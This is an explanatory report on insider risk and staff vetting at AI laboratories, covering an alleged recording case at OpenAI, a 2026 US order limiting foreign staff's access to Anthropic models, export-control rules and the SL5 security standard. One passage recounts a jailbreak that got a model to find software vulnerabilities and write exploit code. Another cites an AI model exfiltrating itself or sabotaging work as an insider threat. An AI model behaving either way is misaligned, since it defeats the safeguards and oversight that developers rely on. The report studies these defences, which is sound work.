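No single sign on OpenAI's own systems would have justified suspicion, but two together might have justified a closer look. Suppose that in the imaginary laboratory of 5,000 staff, 2% ask an internal tool in a given month where executives meet outsiders, and cameras record 5% near the executive room on ten days. Flagging everyone who does the first would pick out 100 people, and flagging everyone who does the second would pick out 250. If the two habits are unrelated, only about 5 harmless people would do both, few enough for an investigator to review by hand.

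In practice the habits are related, because executive assistants, maintenance staff and people with desks nearby look up rooms and then go to them. An investigator could exempt people whose jobs explain the pattern, but would need an accurate list of who does what. The laboratory would also have to identify every employee on hours of film each day, which is expensive and would put everyone under close surveillance. A rule about who may book a room does not by itself keep others out. A lock that opens only for authorised badges would be cheaper than reviewing film, and would record attempts by anyone else.

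The same records became much more useful once staff had found the recorder, because OpenAI then knew which room mattered and roughly when somebody had entered it, and could look for people who had been nearby. The company said its security team used AI to identify the employee. According to Antena 3, staff found the recorder during a routine check. Until that physical search, OpenAI had apparently noticed nothing wrong, despite employing the person for a year and keeping logs. More frequent searches of the few rooms where executives discuss secrets would take some staff time and put no employee under suspicion.

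### What a check at hiring might have found

The published facts about Alfozan's career would have reassured most employers. He studied computer science at MIT, earned a master's degree at Berkeley and worked for Meta for five years. He had no criminal record. He became a US permanent resident in 2020, so the deemed export rule did not cover him when OpenAI hired him five years later.

He also had Saudi ties, which he did not hide. The Los Angeles Times found him listed as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, where a Saudi prince became a partner at around the same time. Prosecutors have not named the royal in the WhatsApp messages. In a recent podcast in Arabic, Alfozan said that he hoped to return home eventually, after building expertise in America, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had advised him to do this in 2016. He also talked about forming a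 group of Saudi professionals to advise companies in the kingdom.

An investigator for a US government clearance would have asked about foreign contacts like these. But many engineers from abroad keep professional ties at home and intend to return, so the answers would not have shown that he planned to record anyone. Calls to restrict foreign staff rely on the same uncertain inference from foreign ties to bad intent, and apply it to far more people.

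A narrower response was available. Suppose a laboratory asks new staff to declare outside affiliations, and one of them lists an investment firm in Riyadh. The laboratory could hire him and tell him in writing to stay out of its dealings with Saudi companies and ministries. If he later searched for messages about a Saudi delegation, he would be breaking a clear rule, and an investigator could ask him about it without guessing at his motives. This would take little effort and leave him free to do his job. The approach depends on staff declaring their affiliations honestly, but an employer can check an affiliation that appears on a public website.

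### Access to weights, code and conversations

OpenAI said in October that, "at this time", it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This was the company's own finding, and it came before prosecutors described the audio files in November. Even if correct, it does not cover what people said in meetings. According to the complaint, executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and the company's technical progress. A laboratory that restricts a file to a few named people can still lose the file's contents if two of them discuss it where they can be recorded.

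The case has drawn attention to older complaints, which NDTV reported from unnamed people, about how much OpenAI's staff can see. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. This does not contradict the complaints, since a company can spend heavily on keeping outsiders out and still give its own staff wide permissions. OpenAI did not say in its reply how many people can open a given project, which would help settle the matter.

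The allegations against Alfozan do not show that he misused access to code, but they do raise a related problem with internal AI tools. An employee who once had to search calendars, shared documents and chat channels separately can now search them all by asking an assistant one question. If the assistant can read whatever its user is permitted to read, permissions that nobody noticed while the information was scattered become much easier to exploit. UA.News reported that investigators also found access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". If that folder was on OpenAI's systems, who had permission to open it matters more than whether the company should have been alerted when he opened it.

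### How laboratories prepare for spies

Some AI laboratories now train staff to recognise approaches by spies, employ investigators who specialise in insider risk, and recruit from intelligence services. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board in 2024.

Training helps most with employees who are loyal but unprepared. A foreign official may start with an invitation to speak or a job offer, and rarely asks for secrets at first. Employees who know how such approaches develop are more likely to report them early. Even with training, they would have found it hard to classify the messages that prosecutors attribute to the Saudi royal, because he was openly recruiting. A useful course would therefore tell staff to report approaches from anyone connected to a foreign government, including friendly ones, and assure them that a report will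 not count against them. Without that assurance, employees with family abroad have good reason to keep quiet. Training is unlikely to stop somebody who has already decided to help a foreign government, but it may prompt colleagues to mention what they have seen.

Insider-risk investigators can compare evidence that no single log contains, such as a search, a camera image and a declared affiliation, and ask the person about it. Google had an investigator on Ding's case but closed it after one call. Investigators need the authority to pursue a case and enough time to do it properly.

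Former intelligence officers have experience with bugs, cover stories and recruitment, but they also bring habits from agencies whose staff agreed to intrusive vetting as a condition of the job. A private company has narrower legal powers, and its staff can leave for a competitor. It can most easily adopt the practices aimed at places and information, such as searching sensitive rooms, keeping phones out of them and telling fewer people about a meeting in advance.

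## The US order that kept foreign staff from Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from giving foreign persons access to its two newest models without a licence. The order also applied to foreign persons on Anthropic's own staff. US export law starts from citizenship and immigration status, whereas a company vetting an engineer can ask about his ties, as OpenAI could have asked Alfozan about his. The department lifted the last of the controls after 18 days, but the dispute over whether laboratories should screen people by nationality has continued.

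### From a jailbreak report to the order

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

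Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on the 12th trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, but a source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Washington time that day giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat.

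Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and Business Standard published Bloomberg's report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic now needed a licence to transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties for not complying. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

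Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the problem or paused access when it learned of the report.

### Why everyone lost access, and what foreign staff lost

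Anthropic suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location but doesn't show immigration status. The order applied to a French student in Boston but not, if "foreign person" had its usual legal meaning, to a French-born permanent resident there. Business accounts were even harder to check because, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, a customer's software may send requests to a model for foreign employees who never log in to it themselves.

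Anthropic could identify its own foreign employees more easily, because US employers have to check each new employee's right to work. Anthropic cut off their access to the two models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. They could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover.

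The number of employees affected is not public, and it depends partly on who counts as foreign. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described an order against "any foreign national", but the letter used the term "foreign person", which normally excludes permanent residents and refugees. Some staff without US citizenship may therefore have had no legal reason to lose access.

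Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. So for four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This sequence makes sense as a way to reopen a service to approved organisations first, but not as a judgement about what a foreign employee might do with each model.

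The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and joint research. None of its published commitments concerned vetting staff.

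Other reported motives for the order also concerned parties outside Anthropic. Semafor reported that US officials worried that a partner with Mythos access, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider, was too closely linked to China. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this. The government could have addressed either worry by reviewing Anthropic's partners and customers, and neither gave it a reason to suspect employees.

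### How the deemed-export rule works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls on goods and technology with both civil and military uses. The bureau's *§ 734.13 Export* gives the legal definition of a deemed export. In practice, an employer works through six questions, which draw on the bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs* and its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024).

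1. Does the rule cover the information? It covers source code and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It leaves out published material, research that scientists ordinarily publish, and object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.
2. Would the employee receive it? Inspecting equipment, reading a document or having a conversation can all count as a release.
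3. Is the employee a foreign person? If not, the rule does not apply.
4. Which country counts? The rule uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain as British.
5. Would the employer need a licence to send the same information to that country? If not, or if an exception applies, the employee may have it.
6. If the employer does need one, will the government grant it? The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the answer arrives.

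Each application covers one person. It includes a passport, a visa, a technology control plan and a résumé that lists any military service and explains every gap in work or study. A person's nationality determines whether the employer needs a licence, but the Bureau also considers the person's history when deciding whether to grant one. Its policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users or be put to unauthorised uses, and if the employer accepts its conditions. Afterwards the employer reports once a year on changes in the person's job or immigration status, so the reports would not reveal a new consulting contract with a state-owned company.

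The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and related technical data, treat nationality more strictly than the Commerce rule. Releasing such data to someone counts as an export to every country where that person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer who was born in China and later became British is treated as British under the Commerce rule, but as both British and Chinese under the arms rules.

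Unlike the ordinary Commerce rule, Lutnick's letter required a licence for every country, so a Canadian engineer needed one just as a Chinese engineer did. It also departed from the rule by treating remote use of a model as an export, a position the law firm Mayer Brown called novel in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

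The letter cited a law on emerging technologies and a regulation against supplying foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for citing the regulation, but the regulation names particular countries, including China and Russia, and nobody had used it to restrict every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, so the court may never rule on that question.

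### What a technology control plan contains

For decades, defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used technology control plans to employ foreign persons under the deemed-export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan. The right-hand column below illustrates what each could involve at an AI laboratory.

| Element | Possible use at an AI laboratory |
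|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named executive answers for breaches and has the authority to stop a project |
| Physical security | Locks keep unlicensed staff out of rooms where teams handle controlled work |
| Information security | Access tiers limit who can use sensitive models, and logs record requests and answers |
| Personnel screening | The laboratory checks immigration status and government lists, and foreign contacts for sensitive roles |
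| Training and awareness | Staff learn that a conversation with a colleague can be an export |
| Self-evaluation | Reviewers compare each person's permissions with their current job |

Information security needs the most adaptation. In most industries, a log of who opened which file shows who received controlled information. An AI model can produce such information on request even if no file contains it. This is especially likely during a cyber or biological weapons evaluation, when staff deliberately try to draw out dangerous answers. Just Security therefore recommends that laboratories log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses. These logs would be valuable to a spy, so a laboratory would need to restrict who can read them.

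A plan would not have exempted Anthropic's staff from the June order, because it supports a licence application but does not replace it. It could have shortened the disruption if the laboratory already had a record of who needed which model and what each person could do with it. For most purposes, a plan should limit the need for licences to a few roles. Some licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but Just Security notes that there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The arms rules are stricter for Chinese nationals, because the State Department's policy is to deny them licences. A laboratory might have to keep its Chinese staff out of certain weapons-related evaluations while letting them use its models for other work.

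### Checking contacts instead of nationality

Section 126.18 of the US arms regulations contains a test that depends more on what people do than on their nationality. According to the law firm Akin Gump, it applies to companies outside the United States that receive American defence technology and employ people of several nationalities. It does not bind US laboratories, but Just Security proposes it as a model for them.

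One route under the section requires the company to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries that the arms rules restrict. The official text in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, lists:

- regular travel to such a country;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it;
- business relationships with people from it;
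- a residence there;
- a salary or other continuing payment from it;
- any other act that indicates a risk of diversion.

Employees also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Nationality alone does not bar anyone. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from some of the restricted countries, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise, according to the text published by FindLaw. The company keeps its screening records for five years.

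A person's contacts can change while their nationality stays the same, so this test suits continuous vetting better than a passport check does. But read literally, "contact with nationals" includes a weekly call to a parent, and almost everybody who grew up in a restricted country would fail. A company that reads it this way would, in effect, be excluding people by nationality again. The test becomes more selective if the company asks who the contact is, whether money changes hands and whether the relationship gives anyone a reason to ask for secrets.

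### Two engineers compared

Imagine two Chinese citizens, Wei and Jun, who work at a laboratory in California on temporary visas. Both apply to join a team that tests how well an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks. Wei advises a chip company partly owned by a Chinese provincial government. It pays him a monthly fee, and he visits its offices three times a year. Jun worked for the same company until 2019 and has had no dealings with it since. His parents live in Nanjing, and he calls them every week.

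| Rule | Wei | Jun |
|---|---|---|
| Order like that of June 2026 | No access without a licence | No access without a licence |
| Deemed-export rule, for technology that needs a licence for China | Licence required | Licence required |
| Deemed-export rule, for technology that needs no licence for China | Access allowed | Access allowed |
| Substantive contacts | Presumed risk | Passes, unless calls to his parents count |
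| Deemed-export rule, after he becomes a permanent resident | Access allowed | Access allowed |
| Substantive contacts, after he becomes a permanent resident | Presumed risk | Passes, unless calls to his parents count |

A rule based on nationality treats the two men the same at every stage. It may keep Jun out, although his link to the company ended years ago, and it admits Wei as soon as he gets a green card, although the company still pays him. The contacts test distinguishes between them and still applies after their immigration status changes.

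The Commerce rules already make a similar distinction in one case, which involves the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations to which exports need special permission. If Wei were on leave from a job at a listed company, the laboratory would need a licence to share with him even technology that it could otherwise send freely to China, because the Bureau of Industry and Security would treat a release to him as a release to his employer. If Jun had worked there but had since left, only the ordinary rule would apply to him.

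Wei may enjoy the work and want the extra money, so failing the contacts test does not make him a spy. The laboratory could ask him to give up the fee before he joins the team, or offer him a role without access to unreleased models. Jun's review might require an interview and a search of company records, a much smaller burden than losing a capable engineer. However, Wei fails the test only if the laboratory finds out about the fee, and Ding hid a similar post from Google.

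### California's limits on confidential checks

A laboratory that doubts an applicant's answers may want an outside firm to investigate. Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates such work. According to Just Security, an employer that uses an outside firm's report must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and give them the right to request a copy.

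These duties create a problem for counterintelligence. If investigators found Wei's fee in a Chinese company filing, their report might show him and the company which record to hide in future. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

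The right to a copy also protects people from mistakes. Many Chinese people share the same name when it is written in Latin letters, so a search may attribute a stranger's job at a state-owned company to an applicant. He can correct the error only if he learns of it. The duties that Just Security describes apply to reports by outside firms, so a laboratory can still ask applicants directly about foreign jobs and payments, subject to other privacy and employment laws.

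National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the Trump administration issued about a week before the Anthropic letter, may offer a way round the difficulty. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that agencies could keep sensitive information to themselves and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. It also proposes that Congress override the Californian procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

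Government help would give laboratories information that commercial firms can't lawfully obtain on their own, such as intelligence on foreign recruiters. But if an agency makes a recommendation without sharing its evidence, the laboratory can't assess it and the employee can't respond. Central Intelligence Agency officers with unresolved polygraph results were in effect suspended for years, and an unexplained warning about a researcher could do the same. The agencies could reduce this risk by letting an independent reviewer see the evidence and hear the employee's side.

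### The dispute over foreign staff

Before the June letter, administration officials floated a broader rule barring foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept it out of the June executive order, according to The Information, as relayed by Just Security. The department's decision to lift the controls on 30 June applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the government could issue a similar letter about another company's model.

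The argument returned after the October arrest of Alfozan, who denies the charge against him. Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a campaign group that wants democratic oversight of AI. According to Mint, she called the situation a national security threat and argued that a spy could do damage without stealing a model, by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are. The group warned about both weak federal oversight and the presence of foreign nationals at AI companies. But an order limited to foreign persons, in the usual legal sense, would not have covered Alfozan or Ding, because both were already permanent residents.

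The best argument for exclusion is that it does not rely on anyone's honesty. Suppose that 1,500 of the imaginary laboratory's 5,000 staff are foreign persons, and that 4 of its 5 malicious insiders are among them. A foreign person would then be about nine times as likely as other staff to be a malicious insider. Barring all 1,500 would stop the 4 insiders and shut out 1,496 harmless people. If the laboratory instead reviewed the same people's contacts, and the review caught half the insiders and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would stop 2 insiders and flag about 75 harmless people. In this example, exclusion stops twice as many insiders but affects about twenty times as many harmless people. Even on these favourable assumptions, fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the people it shuts out are threats. Somebody who thinks a single copied model could cause a catastrophe might still consider exclusion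 justified.

Opponents reply that the United States would also lose much of the workforce that built its lead in AI. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group cited by Just Security. Researchers turned away by American laboratories may go to competitors abroad, and China actively recruits them. After the June letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told staff that the company had argued to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. This account is second-hand, from The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

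The 70% figure includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom are foreign persons, so it does not show how many people a nationality rule would affect. A laboratory can also need foreign researchers without needing to give each of them access to its most dangerous models. Supporters of a narrow exclusion could argue that laboratories would lose little talent if it covered only a handful of roles. That argument does not support a blanket order like the June letter, under which a laboratory with 1,500 foreign persons would have to file 1,500 separate licence applications to put everyone back to work.

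Just Security would instead match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models or run cyber and biological evaluations would also have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, which would be adapted from the guidelines for US security clearances and continue after hiring. This would spare most foreign staff an intrusive investigation and let investigators concentrate on the roles where a mistake could do the most harm.

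The proposal still depends partly on what people disclose, although logs of model use would help to catch employees who lie. The laboratory also has to judge correctly which roles are dangerous. Ding took files about chips and data-centre software, so a scheme that reserved its deeper checks for people with access to weights or unreleased models might have given him only the lightest check.

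## Security standards that match checks to access

An organisation that vets by role works out how much harm the holder of a post could do, then sets the depth of the check to match. The US government does this for its national security posts. The Office of Personnel Management's *Position Designation System* (2017) gives each of these posts one of three sensitivity levels according to the damage its holder could cause. A post can be sensitive because it gives access to classified information, or because of any other duty that would let someone seriously harm national security.

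Security specialists and regulators now apply similar thinking to frontier models. The most detailed standard is voluntary, the EU's code of practice binds only the companies that sign it, and laws in California and New York require each developer to follow a plan it writes itself.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, set out five security levels for AI developers, matched to increasingly capable attackers. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is for systems that could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. An attacker with those resources may find it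 easier to bribe or coerce an employee than to break into a network.

Gekker and colleagues note that the 2024 report also prioritised reducing the number of people with access. Having fewer people to vet makes deep checks practical. Interviewing referees for 200 people takes one twenty-fifth as much work as doing so for 5,000.

The advice suits model weights, which a developer can keep in a few places. In a follow-up report, RAND extended the framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind progress in AI. These are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The files Ding took from Google were closer to this kind of knowledge, as were the meetings Alfozan allegedly recorded at OpenAI, a charge he denies. A short list of people allowed to copy weights would not have made it harder to take the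 files or record the meetings.

### The Security Level 5 standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 to work out what the top level requires in practice. Security staff from frontier laboratories contributed, including OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, though the Task Force does not claim that they endorse the whole text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as combined cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to.

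Its March 2026 draft requires a laboratory to give every post one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights. The laboratory reviews these levels every year and whenever someone's duties change significantly. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but the laboratory may use only sources that a private company can lawfully consult. For SenL-4 and SenL-5 posts, the laboratory also interviews the person and their referees.

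Staff accept more obligations as their access grows. At the two lowest levels, they sign a non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge monitoring. At SenL-3, they must also report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. At SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they accept further restrictions that continue after they leave.

The laboratory repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to every 13 months at SenL-5, so SenL-5 staff are screened only about 40% more often. The levels differ mainly in the depth of the screening. A move to a more sensitive role or a warning from monitoring also triggers a new check. If someone takes a secret outside job at a random point between screenings, the average wait until the next one is nine months at SenL-1 and six and a half at SenL-5. Ding uploaded nearly 600 files in about three months, which is shorter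 than either wait.

Besides screening, Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve any operation on the weights. If one custodian in 1,000 were malicious, about one in a million randomly chosen pairs of custodians would consist of two malicious people. A spy who can recruit a colleague has much better odds. The US government catalogue of security controls that the draft builds on suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

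The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, but does not yet set a figure. For example, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to transfer over a one-megabit-per-second link. Gekker and colleagues warn that a single compromised insider could remove years of research in minutes. A slow link would give the laboratory time to notice a theft by someone its vetting had missed.

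### Who decides, and who needs an escort

Under the March draft, the laboratory assigns the levels itself. A separate framework document contains the criteria for judging the results of the checks. The laboratory's security chief or site manager also certifies its protected rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

Every terminal on the protected network has to be in a "Red Zone", a hardened area that only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. A SenL-4 researcher who tests an unreleased model there needs a SenL-5 colleague present all day. If 200 such researchers work in Red Zones and one escort can watch five of them, the laboratory needs 40 escorts who have passed its deepest check. It could instead raise all 200 researchers to SenL-5, but that would enlarge the group of highly trusted people, which RAND advised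 shrinking.

The Task Force may be changing its approach. A web copy of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), hosted outside the Task Force's own site, gives 4 June 2026 on its front page as the date of the latest update. In that copy, the revised *Personnel Screening* control no longer mentions the Private SF-86. It requires anyone with unescorted access to a Weight Enclave, the smaller area holding the weights, to be vetted "in proportion to that access". If the escort rule narrowed in the same way, most researchers could work without an escort.

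The revised text offers laboratories two routes. In a formal partnership, government investigators would carry out the checks and government officials would decide the result. The Task Force considers this the stronger assurance, but it may require new legal authority. Otherwise, a laboratory can use the five sensitivity levels on its own, with the same 18-month and 13-month intervals as before. The route determines who judges doubtful cases. An official may have intelligence about a person's foreign contacts that the laboratory lacks, while the laboratory knows better what that person could access.

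The Task Force has not decided whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, what counts as an equivalent check for people who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. These questions affect a large part of the workforce at any laboratory that recruits internationally.

### What laws and developers promise

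The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has legal weight that the SL5 standard lacks. It requires signatories to guard against insider threats, "including in the form of (self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by ..." (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Exfiltration here means copying a model out of the developer's control. Under this wording, an AI model that escapes or sabotages work counts as a kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues recognise the same danger but leave specific measures against it to later versions of their standard.

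The code's signatories must also give the European AI Office a description of all the security measures they have implemented, which should include any vetting of staff. The code doesn't bind other frontier developers, but they still have to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have almost identical text, each require a frontier developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and to follow the plan it describes. According to Delaney and colleagues, neither law sets a minimum standard for that plan. A developer that promised only to check criminal records could apparently follow its plan with those checks alone. Public plans still let outsiders compare companies, and breaking one has legal consequences that breaking an internal policy does not.

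Developers recognise the threat from insiders in their safety frameworks, but a general commitment may not cover the most dangerous insiders. Delaney and colleagues cite OpenAI's framework of April 2025, which calls for safeguards that withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. They also quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's tiers of safeguards. Anthropic wrote that defending against them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. Such insiders include people working with a state intelligence service, so ASL-3 excludes the kind of attacker that SL5 is supposed to stop.

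Openly excluding sophisticated insiders is more useful to a regulator than vaguely promising to stop everyone, but the exclusion is hard to apply to individuals. An engineer who copies files to start a company may have no expert help. If a foreign agency later supplies money and technical advice, the same engineer becomes a sophisticated insider without changing jobs or gaining new permissions. A laboratory cannot sort its staff into these two groups in advance, so its checks for ordinary thieves are also its first chance to catch someone a state might recruit.

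### What a company could report about its vetting

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report regularly on the risks of models they use internally. Internal use can begin well before release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some staff also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, to test what a model could do if someone misused it.

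A report would argue that the risk is acceptable by considering an insider's means, motive and opportunity. Vetting mainly provides evidence about motive. Delaney and colleagues ask for:

- a summary of background checks before hiring for high-risk roles;
- breaches of security rules by staff and contractors, including those without malicious intent;
- an account of how the company flags, reviews and responds to worrying behaviour;
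- totals, such as the number of people flagged, where employment and privacy law allows.

Evidence about opportunity includes roughly how many people have each kind of access, with separate figures for weights and helpful-only models. The company would also report whether it logs all use, whether sensitive operations need approval from several people, and whether staff can confidentially report attempts to recruit or coerce them. It would update the report every three months, or within 14 days if an important part of the argument no longer held.

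If the number of people who can copy the weights falls from 500 to 50, the company has clearly reduced its exposure. The number of flagged people is harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues also count a low number as reassuring when vetting is thorough, but it means little without evidence of how well the vetting works, since a useless check that flagged nobody would produce a lower number than one that caught most insiders.

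Tests can help fill the gap. Delaney and colleagues recommend penetration tests in which specialists play malicious insiders, including some backed by a foreign state. If the testers try ten ways of removing a file and monitoring catches eight, a regulator has some evidence of how well the monitoring works. Vetting is harder to test. A company could send applicants with invented careers through its hiring process to see if anyone notices, but it could not readily test whether its interviewers would recognise a real spy.

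The public might see little of this evidence. Delaney and colleagues want developers to put it in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could exploit details of access rules, monitoring and vetting. That is a good reason to hide the questions investigators ask or the behaviour that triggers an alert, but a weaker reason to hide whether a company completed its repeat checks on time or how many people it interviewed before giving them access to weights. Companies could publish this second kind of information and give regulators the rest.

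### The case against commercial checks

Commercial background checks miss risks such as foreign contacts and vulnerability to blackmail, so Gekker and colleagues want AI companies to adapt the government's "whole person" approach, which weighs all the evidence about someone together. The government could extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could offer selected parts of an investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

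Formal clearances for staff and facilities also let a company bid for classified contracts and receive classified warnings about the groups trying to infiltrate it. But the company would need security officers, training and paperwork to keep its clearance, and Gekker and colleagues expect that many companies would have to hire outside firms for some of this work.

Gekker and colleagues' evidence supports some deeper checks better than others. They cite North Korean workers who used stolen identities to get US jobs, and these cases strongly support better identity proofing. They also cite Ding, but as far as is publicly known, his outside contacts began after Google hired him. His case better supports repeat vetting, which they also recommend.

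### Three roles compared

The table applies three of the documents to different jobs. The March draft of the SL5 standard does not assign testers a level, so SenL-3 or SenL-4 in the middle row is an assumption. The last column shows what a company would tell a regulator, because Delaney and colleagues propose a reporting method and do not prescribe checks.

| Role | Thiergart and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
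|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | Disclosure form, periodic criminal record checks, new screening every 18 months | No enhanced check unless the job involves sensitive material | Security breaches and total numbers flagged |
| Tester of unreleased models | The same form, reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs; interviews and travel notices at SenL-4 | Government-style investigation, or selected parts of one, with later updates | Number of testers, including those using models with fewer safeguards; background checks if the role is high-risk |
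| Person able to move weights | Interviews, intensive monitoring, a second person's approval, new screening every 13 months | Investigation to match the most sensitive access, with later updates | Background checks, number of people with this access, approval rules |

The biggest disagreement is over ordinary staff. Thiergart and colleagues would have everyone fill in the long disclosure form, while Gekker and colleagues concentrate on people who handle weights, sensitive code or important research. Having everyone fill in the form gives a laboratory a record to compare with later answers, which helps when someone moves into a riskier job. But the laboratory also collects private information from thousands of people who may never move into one.

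### Cost, delay and missing results

Suppose 200 of the imaginary laboratory's 5,000 staff hold SenL-5 posts and the rest are at SenL-1. The March draft's intervals would require about 3,385 screenings a year, only 185 of them for the SenL-5 staff, who can reach the weights. If screening wrongly flagged 5% of harmless people, about 160 of the roughly 170 false alarms a year would involve SenL-1 staff. Screening SenL-1 staff every five years instead would cut the annual total to about 1,145 screenings and leave the checks on SenL-5 staff unchanged. However, the laboratory would learn less about SenL-1 staff, including engineers who, like Ding, know valuable secrets but cannot copy a model.

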